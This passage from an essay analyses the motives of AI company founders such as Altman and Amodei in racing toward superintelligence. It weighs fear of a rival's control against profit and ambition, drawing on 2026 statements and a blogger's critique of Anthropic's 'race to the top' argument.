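Altman still describes the danger much as he did in 2015. In August 2026, he said he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). People took this as a reference to Amodei, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. A month later, he warned that one person or company might use AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). The feared rival was once Google, then Musk, and is now apparently Anthropic. Altman runs one of the handful of companies he is worried about, and the warning is convenient for his company because a competitor has pulled ahead of it.

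*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason for wanting to lead. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top," in which other companies copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The strategy works better for the company in front, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

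The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. He adds that a company in second place can also set an example. Amodei admits this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. So the wish to set a good example doesn't fully explain the wish to be first. Distrust of whoever would otherwise be first explains it better, and so does ambition.

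Fear of a rival's control explains the motives of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders better than fear of lost income does. Musk and Altman expressed the fear of a rival's control before OpenAI had any shares to divide, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth while keeping their votes. Brockman's notes are the main evidence on the other side, but they describe a desire for a fortune rather than a fear of being poor. At Alphabet and Meta, executives admit to fearing a loss of market position.

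It is much harder to separate fear of a rival's control from a simple desire to be in charge, because both lead a founder to start a company and try to win. The two motives lead to different choices when someone offers a deal that leaves nobody in charge. A founder who is only afraid should accept strict limits on every company, including their own, even if that means losing a lead, while one who wants control will keep finding fault with any limit that applies to them first. The companies have not yet had to choose, since no such limits exist.

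Sharing the money would ease only some of the fears behind the race to superintelligence. A promise that the winner will pay the losers can reassure an engineer who is worried about her income, and perhaps a shareholder. It would not have reassured Altman in 2015, because he was worried about Google getting to the technology first.
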